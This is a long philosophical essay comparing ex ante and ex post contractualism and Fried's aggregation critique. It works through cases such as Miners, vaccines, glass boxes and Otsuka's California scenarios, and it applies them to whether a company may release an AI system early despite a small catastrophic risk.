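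In Miners, the certain loss is a person's life, whereas in the early release it is the investor's money. Suikkanen retells a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau that is closer to the early release. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is sure to hit it. Only one person in the village can operate the detector, but she is weak and will catch pneumonia if she goes out. The injury from the mine would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Each labourer has a 1% chance of suffering it, so each one's complaint is 10 × 0.01, or a tenth, as strong as hers. The ex ante rule therefore allows her to stay in bed. Suikkanen finds this counterintuitive, as most readers probably will.

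The ex ante rule also affects what victims can claim afterwards. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) assumes for simplicity that air passengers get all the benefits of flying and people under the flight paths bear all the risk. In his version, ten million people each have a lifetime risk of one in a million, and Jeb, the Amish farmer, loses an arm. An ex ante contractualist permits the flights because no one's discounted complaint matches what a passenger would lose if the flights stopped. But if $1 million would fully compensate Jeb, and his complaint against the flights was only ever worth a millionth of a lost arm, he is owed only $1. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

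A defender could apply the Decomposition Test again and say that refusing to help Jeb after the accident is a separate action, against which he has a large complaint that would entitle him to help. But anyone who has lost an arm for any reason could say the same, and the argument doesn't explain why the passengers and airlines in particular should pay him.

### How large the risk has to be

Applying the rule to the early release requires a way to compare a small chance of death with a loss of money. Government economists use the value of a statistical life, which they calculate from what people pay for small reductions in risk. For instance, if each of a million people would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

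The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, above the round $10 million used so far. The table uses the higher figure to compare an exposed person's complaint with those of three investors: the saver who loses $300, the investor in the running example who loses $20,000, and the employee who loses $50,000.

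| Added risk of death (p) | Equivalent loss | Stronger complaint: saver's case | Stronger complaint: $20,000 investor's case | Stronger complaint: employee's case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $14.20 | Investor | Investor | Investor |
| 1 in 100,000 | $142 | Investor | Investor | Investor |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,420 | Exposed person | Investor | Investor |
| 1 in 1,000 | $14,200 | Exposed person | Investor | Investor |
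| 1 in 500 | $28,400 | Exposed person | Exposed person | Investor |
| 1 in 100 | $142,000 | Exposed person | Exposed person | Exposed person |

The break-even risk is about 1 in 47,000 for the saver, 1 in 710 for the investor who loses $20,000 and 1 in 284 for the employee. So which side ex ante contractualism favours depends on p. It favours the investor, for example, only when p is below about 1 in 710.

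Only the strongest complaint on each side counts, so the employee's column applies if even one investor is like her. This gives the company an unusual reason to compensate its worst-hit investors. If it makes up the losses of everyone who would lose more than the saver, the risk at which it must delay falls from 1 in 284 to 1 in 47,000.

Because the ex ante rule ignores the number of people exposed, its results can be extreme. If p is 1 in 1,000 and 100 million people are exposed, an early release would kill 100,000 people on average. Yet the rule supports release even if only one investor stands to lose money, and her loss would be $20,000. This is much harder to accept than the result in Miners, where a life was at stake on the other side.

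The verdict also depends heavily on guesses about p. Someone who puts the total risk from AI at 0.1%, far below Amodei's guess, would find the $20,000 complaint stronger even if the delay removed the risk entirely.

The dollar figure is a poor measure of complaints. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission describes the value of a statistical life as a person's willingness to pay for a small reduction in her risk of death. It puts the median US estimate at about $7 million, which would move the break-even point for a $20,000 loss to 1 in 350. Much of the variation between estimates comes from income. A poor person pays less for safety because she has less money, not because she has less to lose by dying. A single national figure avoids giving her a weaker complaint than a rich person, but it still rises as the country gets richer, even though death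 presumably doesn't get any worse. The US Department of Transportation used $9.1 million for 2012 and has since adjusted that figure for prices and real incomes.

Much of the evidence on how people price risk comes from markets, where workers take higher wages for dangerous jobs and customers pay more for safer products. A person who has a risk imposed on her has made no such bargain, so the market price of that risk probably understates her complaint.

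The Commission's notice also bears on which exposed person has the strongest complaint. The Commission's 2024 guidance valued the life of a person under 18 at about $26 million, twice the value for an adult. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, partly because only a few studies supported it. A contractualist has a different reason for giving a child a stronger complaint, namely that the child has more of her life left to lose. If $26 million were right for a child, her complaint would set the threshold for everybody, and the break-even point for a $20,000 loss would be 1 in 1,300.

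Finally, these values come from people's decisions about small risks, and scaling them up to large risks gives absurd results. At $14.2 million per death, a 50% chance of dying is worth $7.1 million, but few people would accept that risk for that sum. Complaints probably grow faster than the table implies once p is large. This doesn't much affect the table's verdicts, because the exposed person already has the stronger complaint in the bottom row, and the prices are more reliable near the top, where the investor has the stronger complaint.

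### Victims whom nobody can name

Rüger's main objection concerns people who are certain to die but whose identity nobody knows. In his variant of Mass Vaccination, the officials have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 whom the selective vaccine can't help, but a computer failure has destroyed the names. Each child now has a 99.9% chance of survival as far as anyone knows, which is worth 9.99, the same as with the risky vaccine. An ex ante contractualist who forbade the selective vaccine when the names were available now has to permit it, and even prefer it to the leg vaccine, although it still can't save the same 1,000 children.

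Rüger then supposes there are two such vaccines, each useless for a different unknown group of 1,000 children. The officials have no reason to prefer either, so they pick one at random. Before they use it, somebody recovers the names of the children it can't help. Rüger thinks it would be wrong to switch to the other vaccine, because that would amount to holding a second lottery to benefit those who lost the first.

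The ex ante rule appears to require the switch, because the first vaccine now leaves 1,000 named children with no chance, while the second still gives every child a 99.9% chance. If somebody then recovered the other computer file of names, and the leg vaccine were available, the officials would have to choose it, which would leave a million children with a paralysed leg.

In Rüger's other example, a villain holds twenty-six hostages in separate glass boxes, twenty-five made of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. A bystander has to decide whether the villain fires at the ordinary box or at the other twenty-five. A shot at the ordinary box will kill the person inside. Shots at the others won't get through, but flying glass will permanently disfigure the people in them and reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander refuses to decide, the villain kills everyone.

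When the bystander can see that Zeta is in the last box, every contractualist agrees that he should save her, because she stands to lose 10 points and nobody else stands to lose more than half a point. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and each hostage is equally likely to be in the last one. If the villain fires at the twenty-five boxes, each hostage's prospects are worth 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or 9.52. If he fires at the last box, they are worth 25/26 × 10, or 9.62. Everyone's prospects are better if the person in the last box dies, so by the ex ante Pareto principle the bystander should choose that outcome.

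The number of hostages is what decides this. With twenty people in the heavy boxes, the two options are exactly equal. With nineteen, the bystander should protect the last box, and with twenty-one he should sacrifice whoever is in it. Nobody in a heavy box loses more than half a point in any of these cases. Rüger objects that this lets many small harms outweigh a death, which is what contractualists set out to prevent. (Barbara Fried presses a related charge against ex ante reasoning in general.)

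Frick's subtitle, *How to count the numbers without aggregating*, points to the reply. Adding hostages in heavy boxes lowers each person's chance of being in the last one, so the number matters because it affects her own prospects, and nobody has to add up harms across people. Rüger also admits that all the hostages would ask for the shot at the last box if anyone could consult them. To follow Rüger, the bystander has to overrule them all for the sake of the person in that box, who would ask for the shot too.

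This is a serious problem for ex ante contractualism, so the lost records seem to be a stronger objection than the opaque boxes. With the boxes, the ex ante contractualist can at least point to a unanimous request. With the lost records, they have to explain why recovering a list of names from computer files should change which vaccine is best when the vaccines and the children have not changed.

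Steuwer defends a different ex ante view that avoids this problem. He counts the complaint of "the child with the vulnerable genes" in full, whether or not anyone knows her name, because she is already a particular person and the vaccine is certain to fail her. He discounts a complaint only when it is still a matter of chance who will suffer. He argues that contractualism concerns what people could justify under ideal conditions, and a missing name shouldn't affect that. The selective vaccine is then equally bad with or without the records, while the risky vaccine remains acceptable if its failures are truly random. Rüger doubts that any events are truly random at the physical level, and if none are, Steuwer could never discount a complaint.

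It's also unclear how Steuwer's view would apply to an AI release. Whether a system has a catastrophic flaw may already be settled on release day. If it has one, everyone exposed may be doomed; otherwise nobody is. In Steuwer's examples of doomed victims, people know that a victim exists but not who she is. The company doesn't know whether there are any victims, so it still has to discount for its own ignorance in some way.

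### Frick's thousand miners

Frick himself accepts that ex ante contractualism sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 people will work in the mine instead of 100. Rescuing the trapped miner would then lead to about twenty more deaths later. Each worker's risk of death still rises by only two percentage points, so under the ex ante rule the company should still rescue him. Frick says the view "goes too far" in this case. He doesn't claim that twenty is the limit, but he thinks that at some number of expected deaths the company must leave the trapped miner and make the mine safer instead.

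Suikkanen's solution, as Rüger reports it, is to make contractualism less ambitious. Other moral principles also help to determine what is right, and one of them concerns how an action affects people's well-being in general. The much greater loss of life in the larger mine can then outweigh the trapped miner's stronger claim. Suikkanen describes the result as a theory of one kind of consideration that makes actions right, rather than a theory of what rightness is.

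Rüger thinks this concedes too much. Scanlon had already limited contractualism to what people owe to each other, but he meant it to cover that part of morality completely. If other principles can override the theory whenever its answer is unwelcome, no example can count against it. Ex post contractualists could also appeal to other principles. They could say that the leg vaccine minimises the strongest complaint but that a million paralysed legs are too great a loss overall, and so reach Frick's verdict without accepting his theory.

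The extra principle doesn't help with the glass boxes either. Twenty-five losses of half a point come to 12.5, more than the 10 points lost by the person in the last box, so a concern for overall well-being also favours killing that person. When everyone has the same chance of being in each position, the option with the best individual prospects always has the highest total well-being too.

Rüger's complaint about untestability is somewhat overstated. A theory with two principles can still be tested against particular cases if its defenders say how much weight each principle has. Frick offers no weights, and the verdict on the early release depends on them. With p at 1 in 100,000, the ex ante rule favours release. But the 1,000 expected deaths are fifty times as many as in the larger mine, so presumably the concern for general well-being outweighs that rule and the company should wait.

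Once general well-being counts, though, the investors' losses can be added up too. With a million investors, the total favours release, as it did for the cost-benefit analyst. Frick could prevent this by adding up only losses of life, but he would then have to explain why financial losses should not be added up.

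## Ex post contractualism: complaints of those who turn out to be harmed

Frick had to add an outside principle because ex ante contractualism gave too little weight to the workers who would later die in the mine. Ex post contractualists count those deaths in full from the start. This is straightforward when people can foresee the outcome, but as Steuwer points out, it isn't obvious what it means to judge a risk by its outcome when nobody knows the outcome.

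### Why Scanlon looked at outcomes

Suikkanen traces the ex post view to Scanlon's first statement of contractualism, the 1982 essay *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*. Scanlon was answering the economist John Harsanyi, who imagined someone choosing principles without knowing whose life she would lead, with an equal chance of being anybody. She would pick the principle with the best average result, even if it left a few people very badly off, because she probably wouldn't be one of them. Scanlon replied that the people who actually lose can still object, because the gamble's appeal to an imaginary chooser doesn't show that their complaint is unreasonable.

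He kept this view in 1998, when he added the objection about lethal medical experiments. He also thought that a low probability of harm doesn't weaken the complaint of the person who suffers it, but does affect how much care other people have to take. Suppose that building a bridge will probably kill a worker. The builders can answer that worker's complaint if they took reasonable precautions.

It is hard to say where reasonable precautions end, because one more safety measure would nearly always save somebody, and that person's death would be worse than the burden the measure places on any other single person. Elizabeth Ashford and James Lenman have both criticised this part of Scanlon's account.

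Suikkanen records that Scanlon endorsed the ex ante view in 2013, in a reply to the philosopher Zofia Stemplowska. Scanlon thereby gave up the claim that a complaint keeps its full strength however unlikely the harm was. This didn't commit him to permitting the medical experiments, provided that Frick's Decomposition Test rules them out.

Other philosophers still defend the ex post view. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, argues for it with a case from Joe Horton. A villain will either cut off one particular person's hand or kill ten people picked at random from ten billion. Each of the ten billion has a one in a billion chance of dying, and so has a much weaker complaint than the person who would certainly lose a hand. The ex ante contractualist therefore has to let the villain kill ten people.

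Whichever ten people he picks, contractualists will agree afterwards that those ten lives mattered more than the hand. They might even pay to reverse the decision. Rüger thinks it is irrational to choose something when you know you will regret it whatever happens. Frick would reply that not knowing who will die is morally relevant to the choice, so there is nothing to regret later. This reply is hard to accept when the only thing left to find out is who will die.

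### Four ways to endanger California

Michael Otsuka devised a series of cases to test what ex post contractualists should say as the harm becomes less certain. In Steuwer's presentation, a comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the American Midwest. The government can stop it by releasing a hazard over Florida, which will cost a man called Bob Johnson his leg. Or it can do something that endangers all forty million Californians. Otsuka's cases are Dust, Wheel and Guns, and Steuwer adds Gas:

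- **Dust:** A dust cloud will kill exactly one Californian, who has a genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is.
- **Wheel:** A giant roulette wheel in the sky spins at random and drops a ball that kills exactly one Californian.
- **Guns:** A gun points at each Californian. Each gun has a 1 in 40 million chance of firing, independently of the others.
- **Gas:** A gas drifts over California. There is a 1 in 40 million chance that it becomes toxic and kills everyone there. Otherwise it does nothing.

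In every case, each Californian has a 1 in 40 million chance of dying as far as anyone knows, and the expected number of deaths is one. But in Guns the chance of at least one death is only 63%, and there is a 26% chance of at least two and an 8% chance of at least three.

Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's version of the ex post view counts a death in full only if somebody is certain to die, and otherwise uses ex ante complaints. Rüger shows that this can change a verdict abruptly. In one example, a villain puts one bullet in a six-chamber gun and fires once at each of six people. If the gun might misfire, nobody is certain to die, and the strongest complaint falls from a full death to about a sixth of one.

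Ex post discounting avoids this sudden drop. If we rank all Californians in each possible outcome from worst off to best off, different people occupy the position of "the worst-off Californian" in different outcomes. The complaint attached to that position shrinks only by the chance that nobody is harmed. In Guns that chance is 37%, which leaves 63% of a complaint against death.

Rüger uses a slightly different formula to deal with harms of several kinds. He takes the strongest complaint in each possible outcome and averages these complaints, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Suppose a product is certain to injure one person, but in one of a hundred equally serious and equally likely ways. Discounting each type of injury separately would yield only complaints worth 1% of an injury. Rüger's average gives a full complaint, which is surely right.

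The table shows the strongest complaint from California in each case, including under Steuwer's own ex ante view, which counts a doomed victim's complaint in full.

| Case | Frick's ex ante view | Steuwer's ex ante view | Ex post discounting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dust | 1/40,000,000 of a death | A full death | A full death |
| Wheel | 1/40,000,000 | 1/40,000,000 | A full death |
| Guns | 1/40,000,000 | 1/40,000,000 | 63% of a death |
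| Gas | 1/40,000,000 | 1/40,000,000 | 1/40,000,000 |

Bob Johnson's complaint about his leg is stronger than a complaint about a 1 in 40 million chance of death, but presumably weaker than a complaint against death discounted to 63% of its strength. So Frick's view implies that we should protect his leg in all four cases, while the ex post view implies that we should sacrifice it in Dust, Wheel and Guns but protect it in Gas.

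Steuwer thinks this last switch is a serious problem for the ex post view, because the expected number of deaths hasn't changed. A smaller example from Rüger shows why the switch happens. Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of death. If exactly one of them will die, at least one death is certain. The ex post view prefers that their risks be independent, which lowers the chance of at least one death to 75% but adds a 25% chance that both die.

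Victor Tadros defends this preference. He thinks there is special reason to avoid a situation in which someone is sure to die, because two deaths are separate losses and nobody suffers both. Steuwer replies that a death is just as bad for the person who dies whether or not somebody else dies too. On Tadros's view, a second death would count for less than the first, which does not seem to respect the second person.

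Otsuka gives every additional death the same weight, so only the expected number of deaths matters. But this requires adding complaints together. In Guns, the chances of death for all the positions (63% for the worst off, 26% for the next, 8% for the next, and so on) add up to one expected death. In Gas, forty million chances of 1 in 40 million also add up to one expected death. Anyone who adds up those tiny complaints to outweigh Bob's leg will find it hard to explain why the football audience can't add up its complaints against Jones.

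Someone might answer that a small chance of death is a different kind of complaint from missing part of a match. Steuwer points out that an ex ante contractualist could say the same about Wheel and add up its small risks too. That would remove much of the reason for preferring the ex post view.

Rüger accepts the result in Gas. He would expose a million people to a one-in-a-million chance of all dying together rather than let one person lose a leg. He grants that some people will prefer Otsuka's answer, but he thinks a theory based only on the strongest complaint can't yield it.

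### People whose fate is already fixed

Steuwer himself distinguishes Dust from Wheel by asking what the president could say to the victim. In Dust, the president can address "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", who is a particular existing person even though the president has never heard of her. In Wheel, "the Californian who will die" doesn't refer to anyone in particular before the wheel spins.

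Suppose the government takes Bob Johnson's leg to avoid spinning the wheel. Bob can ask who needed this from him, but because the wheel will never spin, there will never be an answer. Steuwer concludes that nobody had a complaint strong enough to outweigh Bob's. In Dust, the question would have had an answer, even if nobody ever learned it.

He also argues that none of the Californians could have insisted on being spared. If Bob needed an ambulance to save his leg, a passer-by would have to call one, even if there were a 1 in 40 million chance that it would skid and kill her. If she can't put that risk above Bob's leg when acting for herself, she can't complain that the government didn't do so on her behalf.

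These arguments have merit, but they become harder to accept as the number of victims grows. If the wheel drops ten balls, ten people will certainly die, yet each Californian's chance of death is still only 1 in 4 million, and Steuwer's view still implies that we should protect Bob's leg.

He defends this with the example of a vaccine that would spare forty million people a two-month limp but expose each of them to the same 1 in 4 million risk of death. Most people would probably allow it, even though they'd expect ten deaths. They would also save Bob's leg rather than prevent any number of temporary limps. So if they also think that ten lives matter more than Bob's leg, their preferences are circular. Steuwer avoids this by denying that ten deaths from random risks have to outweigh the leg. He accepts that contractualism has to give way at some number of deaths, much as many people think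 a right may give way to prevent a catastrophe.

Steuwer answers the worry that no event is truly random by arguing that whether something is a matter of chance depends on how it is described. The exact force on a coin may determine how it lands, but nobody can choose to flip it with a force of 0.18345 newtons. People can only choose to flip it, and nothing at that level of description determines how it lands.

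On this account, road deaths are a matter of chance when a government sets the speed limit, but a fatal allergic reaction to a drug is not, because facts about the patient's body already determine it. So two vaccines with the same death rate can get different verdicts, depending on whether the deaths come from random mutations or from patients' genes. Steuwer welcomes this. Drawing on John Broome's work on fairness, he argues that someone who loses a real lottery at least had a chance of winning, while a doomed person never did. Parents choosing between the two vaccines would probably not care about this difference, and it's fair to ask why the health ministry should care so much more.

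### Adding the risk to the harm

Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but adds a complaint about being exposed to risk. He uses Lenman's example of Jones, who plays Russian roulette on Smith. Smith can complain that Jones put him in serious danger even if the gun doesn't fire. If it does, he can also complain about being shot. Suikkanen therefore lets each person combine her complaint about what happened to her with her complaint about the risk she had to live under.

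The extra complaint is supposed to give the right answer in Frick's vaccine case, where the ordinary ex post view favours the leg vaccine. A child who dies after the risky vaccine can complain about her death and about having been exposed to a 0.1% risk of death. A child paralysed by the leg vaccine can complain about the paralysis and about having been certain to suffer it. Suikkanen argues that the complaint about certain paralysis can be so much stronger than the complaint about a 0.1% risk of death that it makes up for paralysis being less bad than death.

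He gives no numbers, but we can work out how much the risk would have to count. On the 10-point scale used for the vaccines, death is 8 points worse than the paralysis. The expected loss is 2 points with the leg vaccine and 0.01 with the risky one, a difference of 1.99. To outweigh the 8-point gap, each point of expected loss has to count slightly more than four times as much as a point of actual loss.

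That seems too high. A child with a paralysed leg would have one complaint about the leg and another, four times as strong, about having been certain to end up with it. This is close to counting the same thing twice. Suikkanen leaves the weight open and says some version of his view will match whatever verdicts turn out to be correct. That protects him from counterexamples, but it also means we can't use the view to work out which verdicts are correct.

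Suikkanen also applies the view to Frick's mine. The trapped miner can complain that he is going to die and that others have broken an assurance to help people in urgent need. These complaints are enough to justify rescuing him, even though two people will later die as a result. In a mine with a million workers, where the rescue would lead to 20,000 later deaths, the people who die can add that they spent their lives under a dangerous rule. Suikkanen thinks this further complaint justifies choosing prevention over rescue, so he doesn't need the outside principle that Frick added. Again, this depends on giving the risk enough weight.

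A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still treated other people badly. Similarly, it seems the public would have a complaint about the early release of an AI system even if the release turned out to be harmless.

But Suikkanen measures risks by how often people suffer a harm under a principle, and nobody has a useful frequency for a catastrophe that could happen only once. He also refuses to discount realised harms, so if the company considers the outcome in which everyone dies, each person has a full complaint and even the tiniest chance of that outcome rules out the release. Only the complaint about the risk remains if the company considers the most likely outcome instead. His examples don't show which outcome it should use.

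### Eight billion people and a one in a million risk

Ex post discounting gives an answer for catastrophes. Neither Steuwer nor Rüger makes the calculation below, which extends their cases to the whole world using invented figures. If eight billion people each have a one in a million chance of dying because of an early release, the expected number of deaths is 8,000.

If 8 billion people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, the chance that nobody dies is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^8,000,000,000, or about e^−8,000. At least one death is therefore practically certain, so the strongest complaint is a full complaint against death. This easily outweighs the investor's complaint about losing $20,000.

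If either everyone dies or nobody does, the expected number of deaths is still 8,000, but the chance that nobody is harmed is now 999,999 in a million. The strongest complaint is therefore one millionth of a complaint against death, the same as the ex ante figure. At $14.2 million per death, it is worth $14.20, less than even the saver's $300.

Disasters that would kill some people but not others fall between these extremes. In the table, the victims are assumed to be a random selection of the world's population, and the chance of disaster is adjusted so that the expected number of deaths is always 8,000.

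| Deaths if disaster strikes | Chance of disaster | Strongest complaint, ex ante | Strongest complaint, ex post | Ex post complaint in dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 of a death | 1/1,000,000 of a death | $14.20 |
| 80 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1/10,000 | $1,420 |
| 800,000 | 1 in 100 | 1/1,000,000 | 1/100 | $142,000 |
| 8,000 | Certain | 1/1,000,000 | A full death | $14.2 million |

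So the ex ante and ex post views agree only when the risk is fully correlated. If the disaster would kill one person in a hundred, the ex post complaint is a hundred times as strong as the ex ante one.

For a given number of expected deaths, the ex post complaint also gets weaker as the disaster gets bigger. It outweighs the investor's $20,000 loss if the disaster would kill fewer than about 5.7 million people, but not if it would kill more. This has the strange implication that the company could answer the public's complaint by showing that the system would kill everybody if it failed.

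Holding the chance of disaster fixed gives another odd result. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the release kills everyone, the ex post view joins the ex ante view in letting one investor's $20,000 decide the matter. The public's complaint would be no weaker on the ex post view if the same chance threatened only one person. (These figures leave out people who would otherwise be born later.)

Rüger's argument from regret, which made the ex post view attractive, doesn't help the public here either. In Horton's case, contractualists could be sure of regretting their choice because ten people would die whatever happened. With an all-or-nothing risk of one in a million, the company will almost certainly have nothing to regret, even though the stakes are highest in such cases.

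### Scattered accidents and systemic risk

Most people would want at least as much caution about a risk to everyone as about ordinary accidents with the same expected number of deaths, but the ex post view demands less. Barbara Fried and others also object that the view is so strict about accidents that it would rule out nearly everything people do.

Steuwer shows that this severity depends on who makes the decision. Suppose polluted groundwater will cost every Californian a little finger unless somebody treats it with a chemical that has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing each person, independently of the others. If the state government decides for everyone, there is a 63% chance of at least one death, and the ex post view probably forbids the treatment. But if Santa Barbara County decides for its roughly 450,000 residents, the chance of a death there is just over 1%. If a complaint against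 death, discounted to 1%, is weaker than a complaint about a lost finger, the county may use the chemical. Every other county of a similar size may do the same, although each resident faces the same choice as before.

An ex post contractualist could reply that people have to judge principles rather than single decisions. A principle that lets every county use the chemical affects the whole of California, so the counties have to consider the 63%. Rüger makes a similar reply to a case of Horton's, in which someone decides for a billion children one after another. He argues that what is right for one is right for all, so the decision-maker should consider the whole series from the beginning. But the same reasoning applies to every county in the world and to every later year. Almost any principle that permits small risks will then lead to somebody's death, so the reply removes the inconsistency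 by making the view even stricter.

Aaron James takes a different approach to accidents of this kind in *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk* (2017). A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, begins with Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that tort law grew up around isolated wrongs such as assaults, while modern courts deal mainly with the accidents of railroads, factories and similar businesses. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017), a reply to James, defines a systemic risk as one that comes from many connected actions, none of which is wrong in itself and each of which contributes almost nothing to the risk.

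According to *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern*, James thinks fairness requires people to take reasonably available precautions, so that each person who bears the risk can expect to gain more than she loses. On this test, driving can be fair even though some people die on the roads, provided the roads are reasonably safe and each person's expected benefits are large enough. A death may be evidence that the precautions were inadequate, but the certainty that somebody would die doesn't give the person who dies a veto over driving.

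James's test doesn't depend on whether deaths come separately or together, since each person's expected gains and losses are the same either way. It compares the exposed person's risk with her own benefits, rather than setting her $14.20 against the investor's $20,000. If she would gain nothing from an early release, the balance is unfavourable to her however small the risk. The company would also have to explain why a few more months of safety work wasn't a reasonably available precaution.

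The test doesn't fit the release perfectly. James is concerned with risks to which each person contributes very little, as drivers do to traffic, whereas a single AI developer could cause a catastrophe by itself. It fits better if many companies release systems that are safe on their own but dangerous in combination. Still, it would be strange to ask less of a company because it was responsible for more of the risk.

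In *On the Normative Relevance of Systemic Risk*, Maffettone and Muldoon (2020) object more generally to strict precautions. They argue that a society with too little systemic risk stagnates because it leaves no room for creative destruction, in which new businesses and methods replace old ones. That is a good reason not to treat every possible precaution as reasonable. It is a much weaker reason to reject precautions against a risk of killing everyone, because new businesses and methods can replace old ones only if people survive.

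Some philosophers doubt that contractualists can handle this kind of risk at all. *Structured Finance and the Social Contract* (2019) questions whether their approach is adequate for some complex financial products, particularly when the risks fall on third parties. Such products typically pool many loans and divide the losses into layers, so that investors in the safest layer lose money only if very many borrowers default together. This is a little like replacing Guns with Gas, because losses become rare but large, and can reach people who never bought the product.

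The ex post view handles scattered accidents badly, and James's test handles them better. But this defect doesn't discredit what the ex post view implies about extinction, because the ex ante view implies the same thing. If one millionth of a complaint is too little to set against a threat to everybody, both views are wrong.

### If the flaw is already there

If the gas becomes toxic, it does so through a random process after the government releases it. A trained AI model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are already in place on release day, so a fatal flaw in them would be more like the gene in Dust.

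Suppose the company thinks there is a one in a million chance that its system has a flaw that would kill everyone. We could apply Steuwer's view in three ways.

The company could treat everyone as having a full complaint because they might be doomed. But then it would be impermissible to release any drug or machine that might have a hidden fatal flaw, however unlikely the flaw was. Alternatively, the company could say that releasing the system is wrong only if it has the flaw. Steuwer rejects such standards because nobody can use them when deciding what to do. The remaining option is to discount each person's complaint by the company's uncertainty about the flaw. Each complaint is then one millionth as strong as a complaint against death, the same as in the random case.

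Steuwer's view does make a difference when a flaw would kill only some people. Suppose an AI system has designed a medicine that everyone will take. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the medicine is fatal to the 1% of people who carry a certain gene, and nobody knows who they are. On Frick's view, each person has a complaint based on a one in a million chance of death. On Steuwer's view, the people with the gene already exist and have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by the medicine, so their complaint is a hundred times as strong.

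The company can also do more about a settled flaw than about a random event, because it can test for a flaw that already exists but can't find out in advance how a random event will turn out. Suppose three months of testing would detect a flaw 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the system passes, the chance that it has the flaw falls from one in a million to about one in ten million. If it fails, the company knows that releasing it would kill everyone.

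This helps the exposed person little before the test, when she can claim only a reduction in risk of about nine in ten million, worth around $12.80 at $14.2 million per death. The investor's $20,000 still outweighs that. Her complaint becomes overwhelming only after the test, which on this reasoning the company was free to skip unless waiting for it would cost no investor more than $12.80.

Steuwer's appeal to ideal conditions makes this result harder to defend, because under ideal conditions the company would also know whether its system was flawed. The cases do differ, since in Dust the government at least knows that there is a victim. But it's hard to see why not knowing who will die should leave a complaint at full strength when not knowing whether everyone will die reduces it to $14.20.

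## Barbara Fried's argument that contractualism must add up costs and benefits

Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, argues that contractualists can't escape aggregation by changing how they measure complaints. Judging complaints by outcomes forbids nearly everything, while judging them by prospects usually leads to the same recommendations as cost-benefit analysis. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried concludes that most of the compromises contractualists have proposed either seem to add up costs and benefits under another name or work only in a few odd cases.

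Fried's argument covers activities that are useful but put other people at some risk of injury or death, such as building, driving and flying. She leaves out crimes, because banning them causes no loss worth counting. She also leaves out the question of who should compensate accident victims.

### Moral gridlock

Suppose a woman knew in advance that building a new bridge would kill her. Her complaint against building it is stronger than any commuter's complaint about a slower journey without it, so she can reject every principle that allows the bridge. Nearly every useful activity eventually kills someone, and that person could veto it in the same way. The philosopher John Broome described this result in 1978 as moral gridlock.

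Scanlon recognized that his rule seems to forbid flying, because a falling aircraft harms the person it hits far more than a ban would harm any passenger. He replied that such a ban would be "too confining". Fried objects that he drops the rule as soon as it becomes burdensome. Scanlon then asks people to weigh their interest in bodily safety against what they would lose under a general ban on risky conduct, which sounds to Fried like letting small benefits to many people outweigh a death.

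This may be a little unfair to Scanlon. A ban on all risky conduct would burden each person heavily, since they could hardly leave the house, so he can reject it without adding up burdens across people. But this defence works only against a total ban. Someone who can't fly still has most of what she cares about, so on the ex post view her complaint is weaker than that of the person killed by the debris.

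### How aggregation comes back

The ex ante view avoids gridlock, since hardly anyone would give up bridges to escape a tiny chance of dying because of one. But Fried argues that each person will then choose the principle that gives her the best prospects, and that this will be roughly the principle with the best total of benefits minus costs.

To see why, suppose the $2 billion that investors would gain from an early release were instead split equally among all 100 million exposed people. Each would gain $20 and bear a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, valued at $142 if a death is valued at $14.2 million. Everyone would want the company to wait. A cost-benefit analyst would compare $2 billion with $14.2 billion and also recommend waiting. The analyst's totals are each person's figures multiplied by 100 million, so the two methods can't disagree.

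Fried's argument relies on four assumptions:

- People have an ordinary attitude to risk. If they were extremely cautious, they would reject anything that might kill them, and gridlock would return.
- They care about other people to an ordinary degree.
- Their preferences about outcomes are normally distributed, so most people are close to the average and few are at either extreme.
- The possible gains and losses are spread evenly, so nobody can expect to do much worse than anyone else.

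She thinks exceptions are uncommon where bodily harm is concerned, because people rarely know in advance who faces an unusual risk.

A contractualist might object that a justification based on prospects isn't addressed to the person who dies. Fried answers with a case from the philosopher John Taurek, in which rescuers can save either five people stranded on one rock or one person on another. If Jane doesn't know which rock she will be on, she is five times as likely to be among the five as to be alone, so she will want the rescuers to save the five. If she learns that she is alone, she will probably change her mind. She is the same individual throughout, so a commitment to justifying things to individuals doesn't settle which of her preferences should count, and contractualists need a separate argument for favoring the later one.

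### Certain and uncertain harm

Many contractualists try to avoid the dilemma by counting a complaint in full when harm is certain and discounting it when there is only a risk. Fried replies that no harm is certain beforehand. A gun pointed at someone's head might misfire, and a runaway trolley diverted towards one person to save five might tip over before it reaches him.

A harm also seems more certain when people count more acts together. Suppose a flu vaccine kills one in every million people who take it, and officials plan to vaccinate ten million. They can say that each person has a one in a million chance of dying, or that they expect ten deaths. Fried thinks it makes no sense to judge the programme differently depending on which description they use.

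Fried finds this mistake in the work of the philosopher James Lenman. He allows a person to drive because the risk to others is tiny, but holds governments to a stricter standard when they set speed limits, because some deaths are practically certain across a whole population. Fried asks whether a driver may then drive at 40 miles an hour on a street where the government ought to set a limit of 25.

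James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, offers a better explanation of Lenman's contrast. The risk from one trip to the shops may be too small for a driver to take into account, while a regulator can see and act on the pattern over thousands of trips. Similarly, a government can respond to the combined risk from fifty AI releases in a way that one company can't. This explains why the regulator has an extra responsibility, but the driver still has to obey the speed limit.

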